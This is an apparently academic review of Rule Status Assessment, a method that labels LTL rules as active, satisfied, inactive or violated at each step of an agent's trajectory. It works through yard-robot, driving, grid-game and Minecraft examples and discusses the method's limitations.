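Researchers who infer rules from business records often use more than two verdicts. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) separates traces that satisfy a rule from traces that satisfy it vacuously. In *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023), Cecconi, Barbaro and colleagues judge each time step. They split a rule into an activator (the "if" part) and a target (the "then" part), and their verdict is "unaffected" wherever the activator is false. With "muddy" as the activator of Rule 3, the verdict is "satisfied"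 at step 2 of the recorded run and "unaffected" at the other eleven steps. In the "no mud" run, it is "unaffected" at all twelve.

These verdicts distinguish the two runs, but not at step 3, where both robots get the verdict "unaffected" because neither is standing in mud. The verdict applies to the step that triggers the duty to wipe, although the duty lasts until step 5.

### Done, under way or still to come

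The recorded run satisfies F washed, "the robot washes at some point". This is true whether the observer looks at step 3, when the robot is still in the yard, step 9, when it is crossing the floor towards the sink, or step 11, when it is washing. A run that began at the sink and ended on the lawn would also satisfy the formula.

Suppose the observer also knows that the robot washes exactly once, but has no idea when. At step 3, there is a 3 in 12 chance that the washing is over, a 1 in 12 chance that it is happening now, and an 8 in 12 chance that it is still to come, and F washed does not change these odds.

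A true summary leaves out more about a moment when the rule has several parts. Rule 2 requires the robot to wash at some point if it is ever inside. At step 9 the robot has gone in but has not yet washed, which is probably what someone watching would most want to know. The verdict "satisfied" covers the whole run, so it doesn't show this.

### Which rules matter now, and why the agent moved

At step 3, the robot has already met Rule 1 by starting outside. Rule 4 applies at every step, so it doesn't distinguish this one. Rule 2 is about washing, which the robot can't do until it is indoors, so that leaves Rule 3. Sorting four rules like this is easy, but inferred lists can be far longer. *Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes* (2020) reports 3,424 constraints for a single log of sepsis cases. These hold to different degrees, and a doctor asking about one patient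 on one afternoon would need only a few.

Finding the relevant rules may still not explain a move, because the same move can serve different rules. Brindise and Langbort describe a car that changes lanes and slows down on three trips, for different reasons each time. In the yard, both robots step onto the mat at step 5, but only the robot from the recorded run is required to wipe before it enters, under Rule 3. None of the four rules requires the other robot to. The reason a robot uses the mat affects what it does if someone moves the mat. It will probably go out of its way to reach the mat if it uses it because of the mud, but will walk straight to the door if the mat was merely on the shortest route.

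*STACHE* (2025) argues that to understand a single action, a person needs to know how stable the decision is and what would change it. A list of satisfied rules answers neither question. Asking narrower questions about the policy helps only partly. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) examines a system for teams of agents that answers questions such as why the agents don't take certain actions in certain states. Its answers describe likely paths rather than one particular run, although they look like local explanations.

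### How much a rule conveys

The size of the gap can be measured. Íncer Romeo, Lohstroh and colleagues (2018), in *A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic*, score a formula by the share of possible traces that satisfy it, counting every trace equally. This share can be turned into bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely:

information in φ = −log₂(traces that satisfy φ / all possible traces)

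With one label p and 12 steps there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible traces, so 12 bits fix the label at every step.

| Rule | Formula | Traces that satisfy it | Bits | Steps it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p holds at some point | F p | 4,095 | 0.00035 | none |
| p holds at step 2 | X X p | 2,048 | 1 | step 2 |
| p holds at the last step | F G p | 2,048 | 1 | step 11 |
| p holds during one unbroken stretch at most | G(p → (p W G¬p)) | 79 | 5.7 | none |
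| p never holds | G ¬p | 1 | 12 | all twelve |

The rule "p eventually holds" excludes only the trace in which p never holds. If all traces are equally likely, the chance that p holds at step 3 is 50% before the observer learns the rule and 50.01% afterwards. The rule "p never holds" leaves only one possible trace, so the observer knows that p is false at every step. How much a true summary leaves unanswered about a moment therefore depends heavily on the form of its rules.

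The number of bits is only a rough guide to how much a summary tells us about a single moment, because it measures information about the whole run. For example, the "unbroken stretch" rule excludes 98% of the traces but only lowers the chance that p holds at step 3 from 50% to 46%.

By the same count, Rules 1 and 2 of the yard convey about 0.00035 bits each, Rule 3 about 2.7 bits and Rule 4 the full 12. Specifying all six labels at every step would take 72 bits. By this measure, most of the summary's information is that the robot never enters an impassable place, which the observer could have guessed.

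The assumption that all traces are equally likely is unrealistic for a robot in a yard. An observer who expected the robot to wash on only one run in four would gain 2 bits from learning F washed, but would learn only that the robot washes, not when. *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (2018) defends measures that depend on the formula alone, arguing that added probabilities are arbitrary and may not reflect how weak the formula is.

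### Finer rules, timed rules and the trace itself

The yard summary can be made less coarse by adding one more rule, F muddy, which separates the recorded run from the "no mud" run and shows that Rule 3 is not vacuous. This is an easy improvement, and rule summaries should probably include it routinely, but it doesn't show whether the mud came before or after step 3.

Adding rules could fix that too, but it would gradually turn the summary into a transcript. Neider and Roy (2025) point out in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that a formula listing every difference between good and bad traces fails to generalise and can become too complex to interpret. A formula that specifies whether p holds at each of the 12 steps conveys 12 bits, as "never" does, but it is much longer, and a run that differs at a single step violates it. More detailed formulas also give readers more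 chances to misread them. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) suggests that even experienced users may read "until" as weak until. A reader who made that mistake with ¬inside U wiped would think that a robot could satisfy it by staying outside and never wiping.

Another option is to attach times to the rules. Signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities, does this with intervals. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, quote a learned formula that requires, among other things, a quantity z to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. For the yard, a timed rule could be "the robot wipes at some step from 3 to 5". An observer with this rule would know at step 3 that wiping is close. However, the rule would fail on a run where the robot reached the mat at step 7. Widening the window makes the rule less likely to fail but also less informative. The statement "p holds at some step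 in the window" conveys 1 bit for a one-step window, 0.19 bits for three steps and 0.00035 bits for all twelve.

Timing doesn't solve the problem of vacuous truth either, because the robot also wipes at step 5 in the "no mud" run. Timed formulas are also hard to read. In an experiment by Siu and colleagues, 62 people judged what such formulas guarantee and were right 45% of the time on average.

The last option is to show the observer the raw trace. Together with the rules, it contains everything needed to work out which duties are in force at step 3, and with twelve steps and six labels this takes little work. But the driving example has 54 labels and 90 time steps, which makes 4,860 true-or-false entries, and the reader would have to apply 21 rules to them. Brindise and Langbort call its raw traces hard to parse by eye. Even after doing this work, the reader would not learn from the trace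 why the agent chose its actions.

### What only a summary can do

Explanations of single moments also leave something out, because they don't support predictions. An observer who knows only that the robot has to wipe before entering on this occasion can't predict what it will do tomorrow. Rule 3 does support predictions, because it applies to mud anywhere, including in yards where nobody has watched the robot. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues mention classifying unseen behaviour as one use of LTL formulas. An observer could notice from a hundred explanations of single moments that the robot always wipes after mud, but that would be inferring a rule by hand.

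Habits also show up only over many runs. An observer who asks only about the rare run when wind blows the robot past the mat could easily conclude that the robot is careless. In an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) say that explanations of long-term behaviour are critical for judging an agent's overall competence, while explanations of single actions show the immediate context of a choice.

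Summaries can also be used to compare agents, or one agent at different times. Cecconi and colleagues track how well a log fits a whole set of rules and use changes in the fit to detect shifts in behaviour. They warn against averaging the scores of separate rules. In their example, one rule applies 100 times and always holds, while another applies twice and fails once. The average score is 75%, although there was only one violation in 102 cases. Ranking two robots by average score could therefore place the better one below the worse one.

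Some researchers are trying to make summaries easier to use. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses language models to describe an agent's patterns of behaviour in plain language. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) notes that the common kinds of global explanation are static, and presents ASQ-IT, an interactive tool that shows users demonstrations of the agent's behaviour. Interaction lets users steer a summary towards what puzzles them, but a demonstration from one run still doesn't explain what the agent did in another.

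A true summary also leaves open how far to trust its predictions. Veronese and colleagues note that high-level summaries drawn from a limited set of trajectories typically come with no formal way to check how well they apply to new situations. No yard run shows what the robot does when it is muddy and there is no mat. Rule 3 predicts that it will stay outside until the run ends. If it goes indoors anyway, the rule's prediction will be wrong even though the rule accurately summarised the recorded run.

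## Giving each rule a status at every time step

Brindise and Langbort developed Rule Status Assessment (RSA), the method that produces pointwise-in-time explanations, to describe a rule's status at one moment of a run. RSA takes a finished trace and a list of LTL rules, which may come from rule inference or from knowledge of the agent's policy. For any time step, it labels each rule as active, satisfied, inactive or violated. It can also label the parts of a rule, which provide most of the useful answers in the yard.

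The simplest case is an "eventually" rule. In the recorded run, the robot wipes its feet at step 5, so the rule F wiped is active from step 0 to step 5, satisfied at step 5 and inactive from step 6. An observer can tell from these statuses whether the wiping is still to come, happening now or over.

### The four statuses

Every status depends on two time steps, a starting step s and a query step t. RSA evaluates the rule on the suffix of the trace from s to the last step n. The observer asks about the rule's status at t, which can be any step from s to n.

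The definitions also need the idea of an arbitrary suffix, a stretch at the end of the trace that can no longer stop the rule from holding. The suffix from t is arbitrary for a rule φ if φ holds at s whatever the truth values of φ's arguments from step t onward. For example, suppose F wiped is read from step 0 and the robot wipes at step 5. The rule then holds whether or not the robot ever wipes again, so the suffix from step 6 is arbitrary. The suffix from step 5 is not, because the rule would have failed if the robot had skipped the mat and never wiped later.

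The precondition of a rule is its "if" part. For a rule of the form φ₁ → φ₂, the precondition is φ₁. Every other rule has the precondition "true", which always holds.

In the table, ρˢ is the suffix from step s, ρˢ ⊨ φ means that φ holds on that suffix, and ψ is the precondition of φ.

| Status of φ at t | Formal condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| active | ρˢ ⊨ φ, ρˢ ⊨ ψ, and ρᵗ is not arbitrary | the rule holds, its "if" part is true, and events from t onwards still matter to it |
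| satisfied | φ is active at t, and either t = n or φ is not active at t + 1 | t is the last step at which the rule is active |
| inactive | ρˢ ⊨ φ, and φ is not active at t | the rule holds, but its "if" part is false or events from t onwards no longer matter |
| violated | ρˢ ⊭ φ | the rule fails on the suffix from s |

A satisfied rule is always active as well, so F wiped has both statuses at step 5. A run satisfies a rule if the rule holds at step 0, but this is different from the *status* satisfied, which a rule has at one step at most. An inactive rule also holds. A rule that fails on the suffix from s is violated at every step from s to n.

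### Computing the statuses

RSA first splits a rule into a tree. The whole rule is at the top, each part has its own arguments below it, and the leaves are single labels. The tree for Rule 3 has seven nodes on five levels:

| Node | Formula |
|---|---|
| 3 | G(muddy → (¬inside W wiped)) |
| 3.1 | muddy → (¬inside W wiped) |
| 3.1.1 | muddy |
| 3.1.2 | ¬inside W wiped |
| 3.1.2.1 | ¬inside |
| 3.1.2.1.1 | inside |
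| 3.1.2.2 | wiped |

The algorithm then works upwards from the leaves. For a node and a starting step, it computes four sets of time steps, one for each status. Each operator has its own module, a short procedure that computes a node's sets from those of its children.

| Node | What the module does from starting step s | Violated if | Active at | Satisfied at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| label p | looks at step s | p is missing from step s | s | s |
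| φ₁ → φ₂ | looks at φ₁ at s, then at φ₂ if φ₁ holds | φ₁ holds at s and φ₂ does not | s, if both hold; no step, if φ₁ fails | s, if both hold; no step, if φ₁ fails |
| F φ | scans forward to the first step t′ where φ holds | there is no such step | s to t′ | t′ |
| G φ | scans forward to the end, or until φ fails | φ fails at some step | s to n | n |
| φ₁ U φ₂ | scans forward to the first step t′ where φ₂ holds | φ₁ fails before φ₂ holds, or φ₂ never holds | s to t′ | t′ |
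| φ₁ W φ₂ | scans as for U | φ₁ fails before φ₂ holds | s to t′, or s to n if φ₂ never holds | t′, or n if φ₂ never holds |

If the node holds, the module marks the remaining steps from s to n as inactive. Like the module for a label, the modules for "not", "and" and "or" check only step s. "Next" is active at s and s + 1.

The modules for U and W give different results if the robot stays outdoors after the mud and never reaches the mat. Evaluated from step 2, ¬inside W wiped is active until it is satisfied at step 11, whereas ¬inside U wiped is violated at every step from 2 to 11.

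A module uses its children's sets only to check whether a child is violated from a given starting step, which amounts to checking whether the child is false there. It ignores the steps at which the child was active. Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime* that a parent's status depends only on the truth values of its children. This keeps the modules short, but it also means a trigger such as the mud at step 2 does not show up in the status of the whole rule.

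The user picks a node, a starting step and a query step, and the program looks up which of the node's four sets contain the query step.

### Correctness and running time

Brindise and Langbort prove that each module returns sets that match the definitions whenever it receives correct sets for its children. Leaves have no children, so their sets are correct, and so are those of every module above them, up to the whole rule.

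The proof for F φ illustrates the approach. The module scans forward from s and stops at the first step t′ where φ holds. If it finds none, F φ fails, and the module correctly marks every step as violated. If it finds one, F φ holds, and every suffix that begins after t′ is arbitrary because φ has already held. A suffix that begins at t′ or earlier is not arbitrary, because φ has not held before it begins, so the rule could still fail. The active steps are therefore exactly those from s to t′.

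This theorem guarantees that the program computes the statuses as defined, but for some rules those definitions fit badly with what people mean by "active" or "satisfied".

The running time depends on how the program handles repeated work. In the first version of the algorithm, a module passes each starting step it needs down to its children, which compute their sets and return them. On a trace of |ρ| steps, a node with two children can set off up to 2|ρ| computations, each of which can set off 2|ρ| more on the next level down. For a tree with L levels, this gives an upper bound of

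O((2|ρ|)^(L−1))

which Brindise and colleagues still quote in 2024. For Rule 3 on the twelve-step run it comes to 24⁴, or about 330,000 computations. On a run of 90 steps, the length of the driving example, it would exceed a billion.

The bound is very pessimistic for a rule like this one. Evaluating an implication involves only one starting step and skips the "then" part whenever the "if" part is false. Working out the status of Rule 3 from step 0 of the recorded run takes 38 module computations, even without storing anything.

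The final version stores its results and works from the leaves upwards, so a parent's module only has to load its children's sets. Each node needs one computation per starting step, and each computation scans at most |ρ| steps, so the work grows in proportion to the number of nodes times |ρ|². A deeper tree now adds work only because it has more nodes. For Rule 3, the module scans at most 7 × 12 × 12 = 1,008 steps on the yard run and 56,700 on a 90-step run.

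### Statuses on the recorded run

For Rule 3, the stored results look like this:

| Starting step | muddy | ¬inside W wiped | muddy → (¬inside W wiped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | violated | active up to step 5, satisfied at 5 | inactive |
| 2 | active and satisfied at 2 | active from 2 to 5, satisfied at 5 | active and satisfied at 2, then inactive |
| 3, 4 or 5 | violated | active up to step 5, satisfied at 5 | inactive |
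| 6 to 11 | violated | violated | inactive |

A "violated" label means only that the formula is false at that step. For example, "muddy" is violated from step 3, but nobody has done anything wrong. The formula ¬inside W wiped is violated from step 6 onwards because the robot is indoors from step 8 and does not wipe again. This breaks no rule, since the robot is not in mud at any of those steps.

The implication in the last column is never violated, so the module for G finds that Rule 3 holds. The statuses of the four whole rules, read from step 0, are:

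| Rule | Active at | Satisfied at | Inactive at | Status at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: F outside | 0 | 0 | 1 to 11 | inactive |
| 2: F inside → F washed | 0 | 0 | 1 to 11 | inactive |
| 3: G(muddy → (¬inside W wiped)) | 0 to 11 | 11 | none | active |
| 4: G(¬impassable) | 0 to 11 | 11 | none | active |

For someone asking about step 3, this cuts the list from four rules to two, but it doesn't yet explain what the robot is doing on the grass, so Brindise and Langbort then query the parts of Rule 3. The implication, read from step 2, is active and satisfied at step 2, because the robot is in mud and stays out until it wipes. The "then" part, read from the same step, is active from step 2 to step 5 and satisfied at step 5.

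This answers the observer at the window. At step 3 the robot has a duty to stay outside until it wipes. That duty began with the mud at step 2 and will end at the mat. The activator-based verdicts of Cecconi and colleagues marked only step 2. RSA does better at step 3 because it gives the rule's "then" part its own status, which lasts as long as the duty.

The answer depends on reading the "then" part from step 2, because the same part is violated when read from step 6. Someone who didn't know about the mud would first have to find the right starting step. Brindise and colleagues later built an interactive version of RSA that chooses starting steps automatically.

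### The same rule without mud or without wiping

The "no mud" and "no wipe" runs show how much of this answer depends on querying the right parts.

| Part of Rule 3 | Starting step | Query step | Recorded run | No mud | No wipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole rule | 0 | 3 | active | active | violated |
| muddy → (¬inside W wiped) | 2 | 2 | active and satisfied | inactive | violated |
| ¬inside W wiped | 2 | 3 | active | active | violated |

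Rule 3 as a whole has the same status with and without mud. The definition of "active" guards against vacuous truth by excluding any rule whose precondition is false, but this check applies only to the outermost operator. In Rule 3 that operator is G, so the precondition is "true", and the check ignores the "if muddy" one level down. Any "always" rule that holds is therefore active at every step, and the status of the whole rule adds no information beyond the fact that the run satisfies it.

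Querying only the "then" part doesn't help either. In the "no mud" run the robot also stays outside from step 2 until it crosses the mat at step 5, so ¬inside W wiped gets the same statuses as in the recorded run. A program that reported this part as a duty would, in the "no mud" run, report one that never arose. It also has to check that the implication was active at the same starting step, which is the only line of the table that differs between the two runs.

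In the "no wipe" run, Rule 3 is violated at all twelve steps, including steps 0 and 1, when the robot has not yet met any mud and could still keep the rule. A user who asks about step 1 gets the answer "violated" because of something that happens at step 8. The implication is more informative because it is violated when read from step 2 and inactive when read from any other step, which shows that the mud at step 2 triggered the duty.

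It doesn't locate the breach, though. The implication is violated at every step from 2 to 11, so the statuses don't distinguish step 8, where the robot goes in with muddy feet. A runtime monitor, which is a program that checks a rule while the trace is still growing, can find the step at which the rule becomes impossible to keep.

### Unfinished tasks that look finished

At step 9 the robot is indoors and still has to wash under Rule 2, but RSA marks the rule as inactive. The implication module evaluates the rule only at the starting step. At step 0, F inside and F washed are both true of the run, so the rule is active and satisfied before the robot has moved, and inactive at every later step. Rule 2 would also be marked inactive at step 9 for a robot that stayed on the grass all day.

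Brindise and Langbort deal with this by querying the two halves, read from step 0:

| Part of Rule 2 | Active at | Satisfied at | At step 3 | At step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F inside | 0 to 8 | 8 | active | inactive |
| F washed | 0 to 11 | 11 | active | active |

At step 9 the statuses of the two halves describe the situation correctly, as the robot has been inside and still has to wash. At step 3, "F inside is active" means only that the robot has not gone in yet and will do so later in the run. It may sound as if going inside were one of the robot's tasks, but F inside is the condition of Rule 2, and none of the four rules requires the robot to go in.

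Nested "eventually" rules cause a similar problem. Brindise and colleagues use the example of a drone that must collect a sample from one of three places and then deposit it at a fourth:

F((q1 ∨ q2 ∨ q3) ∧ F d1)

Suppose the drone collects a sample at step 4 and deposits it at step 9. The argument of the outer F means "the drone is at a collection point, and it reaches the deposit point now or later". This is first true at step 4, because the deposit comes later in the recording. The F module therefore marks the whole rule as satisfied at step 4 and inactive from step 5, so the rule looks finished at step 7 even though the drone is still carrying its sample.

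The inner part, F d1 read from step 4, is active until step 9, so the information is available one level down, as it was for Rules 2 and 3. But a user who looks only at whole rules would be misled more seriously here, because "inactive" suggests that the drone's task is over, while "active" for Rule 3 is true but uninformative.

### Equivalent rules with different statuses

Two formulas with the same meaning can get different statuses because the modules depend on how a formula is written. All of the formulas below hold on the recorded run, and the two formulas in each pair are true of exactly the same runs.

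| Formula | In words | Active at | Status at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬impassable | always not in an impassable place | 0 to 11 | active |
| ¬F impassable | never in an impassable place | 0 | inactive |
| F washed | washes at some point | 0 to 11 | active |
| F F washed | at some point, will wash at some point | 0 | inactive |

Rewriting the first formula, Rule 4, as ¬F impassable moves it from the active list to the inactive list at step 3, even though the robot's obligations are unchanged. Similarly, combining all four yard rules into one with "and" would produce a rule that is active at step 0 and inactive at every later step.

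This is partly defensible, because rules are usually written the way people think about a task, and the wording can carry useful information. In the formula muddy → (¬inside W wiped), mud is the trigger. The equivalent formula ¬muddy ∨ (¬inside W wiped) has no trigger, so it has no "if" part that could be false. Read from step 3, the implication is inactive and the "or" version is active and satisfied. It seems reasonable for RSA to treat them differently, since the first contains a hint about when the rule matters. It's hard to defend treating "never" and "always not" differently on the same grounds.

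The problem is worse when the rules come from a learning program, which may return the first of several equivalent formulas it reaches. Some learners skip redundant formulas such as F F p. A sensible precaution would be to rewrite every rule in one standard form before computing statuses, for example by replacing ¬F with G¬, removing repeated operators and splitting rules joined by "and". This would make the statuses consistent across rules, but not necessarily more intuitive. For example, Rule 2 is already in a natural form but is still inactive at step 9.

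### Unfinished runs

RSA needs the whole trajectory because its definitions allow a rule to be active at step 3 only if it holds on the suffix, and whether it holds may depend on the last step. Brindise and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Brindise describes the method as a tool for diagnosing runs after they have ended.

The yard example shows what happens when someone uses the method on a recording that stops early. The table gives the status of Rule 2 at step 3, read from step 0, for recordings of different lengths.

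| Last recorded step | What the recording shows | Rule 2 at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | the robot has not gone in | inactive |
| 8, 9 or 10 | it has gone in but not washed | violated |
| 11 | it has gone in and washed | inactive |

The robot's actions up to step 3 are the same in every row. If a user ran the program again after each new step, the status of step 3 would change to "violated" when the robot reached the door, and change back when it reached the sink. The robot had not broken the rule at any point in between, because it still had time to wash.

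Ending the recording early can also make a rule look satisfied. If it ends at step 4, the formula ¬inside W wiped, evaluated from step 2, is active from step 2 to step 4 and satisfied at step 4. The robot has not wiped, but it has stayed outside until the end of the recording, which is enough to satisfy weak until. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) keeps one module per operator but is meant for runs still in progress.

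### Choices that no rule explains

Brindise and Langbort also acknowledge that RSA covers only constraints and doesn't explain decisions that a planner makes because they are more efficient or better. In the yard, a robot that stood on the grass for all twelve steps would satisfy all four rules, because it would be outside, it would never be in an impassable place, and Rules 2 and 3 would be vacuously true. So the rules cannot explain why the recorded robot headed for the door at steps 6 and 7, or why it walked through the mud at step 2, which gave it a duty it could have avoided. Perhaps the muddy route was shorter, but route lengths appear in neither the trace nor the rules.

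An active status doesn't show that the agent acted because of the rule, since RSA uses only the trace and the rules. "The duty to wipe is in force at step 3" therefore describes only how the run relates to the rule. It is reasonable to treat the duty as part of the reason for the robot's next move if we already know that the agent plans under this rule, but much less so if we inferred the rule from recordings.

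Brindise and Langbort suggest adding information about what the planner was optimising and, for reinforcement learning agents, internal data such as the Q function, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. That would bring the agent's own preferences into the explanation, but RSA would no longer work on a black box. It also would not show whether statuses help the people who read them, which Brindise and colleagues say still needs study.

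## Choosing which moment and which part of a rule to inspect

RSA produces too many statuses to read one by one. Each part of a rule has a status for every pair of starting step and query step, which makes 78 on the twelve-step yard run. The four yard rules have 17 parts, counting each whole rule as a part, so their full table has 1,326 entries. On longer runs, each part would have 4,095 statuses for 90 steps and almost 5.8 million for 3,400 steps.

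To get an answer from such a table, someone has to pick a query step, a part of a rule and a starting step. The query step usually comes with the question, since people ask about a moment that puzzled them. The starting step is harder to choose, because the useful one may come before the query step, as step 2 does for a question about step 3 of the yard run.

### One lane change with three explanations

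Brindise and Langbort's driving example has 21 rules, 54 labels and three trips of 90 time steps, with up to 14 labels true at once. On every trip, the car slows down and changes lanes to the left at step 34. They ask what is happening at that step.

Asking about whole rules gets nowhere. Twenty of the 21 rules begin with "always", so they are active at every step of any trip that satisfies them. The remaining rule, F goal, stays active until the car arrives at step 90. The useful information is one level down, in the "if … then" parts, which are active only where their conditions are true. Brindise and Langbort read these parts from step 34 and keep the active ones:

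| Trip | Rules that apply at the lane change | What is going on |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn | move left before a left turn if the lane is clear; slow down before a turn; if fuel is low, visit a gas station before the goal | the car is about to turn left, and it also needs fuel |
| Roadworks | move left when the road requires a merge and the lane is clear; stay slow until the end of a construction zone | the car is merging for a construction zone |
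| Close traffic | slow down if the following distance is short; if the left lane is also clear, change lanes at the next step | another vehicle has moved in too close ahead |

Each answer omits most of the 21 rules. For example, the rule about using the wipers in the rain is irrelevant to all three lane changes.

On the close-traffic trip, reading the rules from step 34 explains why the car slows down but not why it changes lanes. The lane-change rule concerns the *next* step, so it came into force at step 33. Brindise and Langbort found this rule by checking which other rules had a time of interest close to step 34. In the yard, the only time of interest for Rule 3 is step 2, where the robot meets the mud.

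The lane-change rule, as written, doesn't quite fit the trip. At step 34 the following distance is still short and the left lane is still clear, so the rule requires another lane change at step 35, but the car doesn't make one. A strict check would mark the whole rule as violated.

The explanations also depend on labels such as "want-turn-left", which record what the car intends. Someone watching a black-box car would not have these labels, and the rules about turning could not explain anything without them.

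Brindise and Langbort chose all of these queries by hand. They suggested training a neural network on the queries that people make and called for a better way to find useful query times. A year later, Brindise and colleagues proposed two heuristics that need no training.

### Finding when a task starts and finishes

The global trigger heuristic applies to rules of the form G(φ₀ → φ₁), such as Rule 3 of the yard. It works in three steps:

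1. Find the first step at which φ₀ holds. This is the trigger time.
2. Read φ₁ from the trigger time.
3. Find the first step, from the trigger time onwards, at which φ₁ is satisfied or inactive. The task is done at this step.

In the recorded yard run, Rule 3 triggers at step 2 and the task is done at step 5, so the robot still has to stay outside at step 3. In the "no mud" run, the rule never triggers. The heuristic therefore gives the right answer for both robots without anyone having to guess a starting step.

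The heuristic stops at the first trigger, so it can miss later duties. If the robot used the mat, crossed the yard's other patch of mud, and wiped again before going in, the heuristic would still report only steps 2 and 5.

It also fails on a rule from the same paper. The drone that collects samples has to visit charging station c1 before any collection or deposit point whenever its battery is low:

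G(lb → (F c1 ∧ (¬(q1 ∨ q2 ∨ q3 ∨ d1) U c1)))

The "then" part joins two requirements with "and". RSA's module for "and" is active only at its starting step, so the heuristic would mark the task as done at the step where the battery runs low, no matter how long the drone then took to reach the charger. Writing the two requirements as separate rules avoids this.

### Following an agent through training

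Brindise and colleagues tried the trigger heuristic on Treasure Hunt, a small grid game. The agent earns 50 points for collecting a key, 50 for opening a door and 100 for reaching a treasure chest behind the door. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning, saved its policy at every training iteration and ran each saved policy 100 times.

Developers usually track training by average reward, which here improved noticeably at iterations 20 and 45. But an average of 50 could mean that every run gets only the key, or that a quarter of the runs reach the chest and the rest achieve nothing. To tell these cases apart, Brindise and colleagues used RSA to plot when runs satisfied F key, F open_door and F treasure_chest. The agent began to open the door at iteration 20 and did so more consistently up to iteration 40. It first reached the chest at iteration 24 and did so more often after iteration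 35.

The task of collecting the key and opening the door, written as G(key → F open_door), was tested in 25 runs at each of iterations 20 and 40. At iteration 20, the agent never reached the key in 4 runs, reached it without opening the door in 20, and completed the task in 1, at step 24. At iteration 40, it completed the task in 11 runs, and in 7 of those it took at most ten steps to get from the key to the door. The agent clearly improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because, with samples this small, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 20% at iteration 20 and from 27% to 63% at iteration 40.

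These figures count completed tasks, which is better than counting the runs that satisfy the rule. At iteration 20 the rule holds in 5 of the 25 runs, but in 4 of those only because the agent never reached the key. An untrained agent that never found the key would satisfy the rule every time, and its score would get worse as it learned to pick up the key.

At iteration 32, runs appeared on average to reach the chest sooner than they opened the door, although the chest is behind the door. Looking at the 100 runs one by one explained this. Only two of them reached the chest, both at around step 26, while most runs that collected the key did not open the door until step 25 or much later. The average for the door therefore included many slow runs that never reached the chest.

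A made-up example shows the same effect. Suppose three runs open the door at steps 24, 40 and 44, and only the fastest goes on to reach the chest, at step 26. The average step is then 36 for the door and 26 for the chest. Comparing the two times only on runs that did both would remove the paradox, since the averages would be 24 and 26.

### Asking about one moment automatically

The trigger heuristic suits a developer comparing many runs. Brindise and colleagues developed Interactive Rule Status Assessment for someone asking about one moment of one run. The user supplies a query step t* and a depth that limits how far down each rule's tree the program goes.

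The program begins with the whole rules, read from the first step of the run. It reports the status of each rule at t* and then goes down to the rule's arguments. The starting step for the arguments depends on the status it has just reported:

| Status of a rule or part at t* | Starting step for its arguments |
|---|---|
| active or satisfied | t* |
| inactive, but satisfied at an earlier step t′ | t′ |
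| inactive, and not satisfied at any earlier step | t* |
| violated | the starting step of the rule or part itself |

The program repeats this at each level until it reaches the chosen depth. The reasoning behind the table seems to be that the user wants to know which parts of a rule hold now and which are missing while the rule is still active, and what finished it once it is finished.

This works well for Rule 2 of the yard, which is inactive at step 9 although the robot still has to wash. The rule's status at step 0 is "satisfied", so the program reads both halves from step 0 and finds that the washing is unfinished. Brindise and Langbort needed hand-picked queries to find this.

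### Five questions about a Minecraft run

Brindise and colleagues tested the interactive program on one run of 3,400 steps by an agent that had learned to play the video game Minecraft from online videos. They gave it five rules and a depth of 3, and they asked about steps 400, 450, 550, 600 and 1000. Each query took 2.45 seconds on average. The results for the last two steps were:

| Rule | In words | Step 600 | Step 1000 |
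|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no pickaxe before there is a crafting table | inactive | inactive |
| 1 | no wooden pickaxe until there are planks | inactive | inactive |
| 2 | no cobblestone until there is a wooden pickaxe | inactive | inactive |
| 3 | no stone pickaxe until there are cobblestone and a stick | active | inactive |
| 4 | iron ore or coal at some point | active | active |

At step 600 the agent already has a crafting table, planks and a wooden pickaxe, which it got at step 592. Rule 3 is still active, and its parts show that the agent has a stick but no cobblestone, so it can't make a stone pickaxe yet. At step 1000 it has had both the stick and cobblestone since step 885, and only the ore or coal is missing.

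This is a clear account of the agent's progress, but rules 0 to 3 describe how the game works, and no player can break them. The user can therefore learn from their statuses what the agent has collected, but little about how it makes decisions. A list of the agent's possessions and when it acquired each one would give the user most of the same information.

Rule 4 is the agent's goal, and its status at a given step depends partly on what happens later. If the rule is "active" at step 1000, the user can tell that the agent will find iron ore or coal before the run ends. Brindise and colleagues recommend the method for people watching an agent at runtime, but RSA needs the full trajectory, so for now those people would have to wait until the run is over.

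Neither paper tested its queries on users. Brindise and Langbort expect status queries to cut the number of rules a person has to consider, and Brindise and colleagues judge the Minecraft output to be intuitive, at least for a user who already knows the rules. Both are reasonable guesses by people who know the notation well. Brindise later wrote that people may ignore even a well-trained agent in a shared task if they are unsure what it intends. There is no evidence yet on whether a list of statuses would help.

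### A duty that began one step earlier

The yard run shows a more serious problem. Suppose the observer at the window runs the interactive program with t* = 3 and enough depth to reach the parts of the implication in Rule 3. The table gives the output for this rule on the recorded run and the two altered runs, with the program's starting step in brackets.

| Part of Rule 3 | Recorded run | No mud | No wipe |
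|---|---|---|---|
| whole rule | active (0) | active (0) | violated (0) |
| muddy → (¬inside W wiped) | inactive (3) | inactive (3) | inactive (0) |
| muddy | violated (3) | violated (3) | violated (3) |
| ¬inside W wiped | active (3) | active (3) | violated (3) |

On the recorded run, Rule 3 is active at step 3, so the program reads the implication from step 3. The robot is on the grass at that step, so "muddy" is false and the implication is inactive. The robot is still under the duty that began at step 2, but a user would reasonably conclude from this result that the rule about mud requires nothing of the robot at step 3.

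The published pseudocode confirms this result. If a part is active at t*, the program stores t* as the starting step of all the part's arguments and doesn't search for an earlier step at which the condition was true. The program would report the implication as active only if the user asked about step 2.

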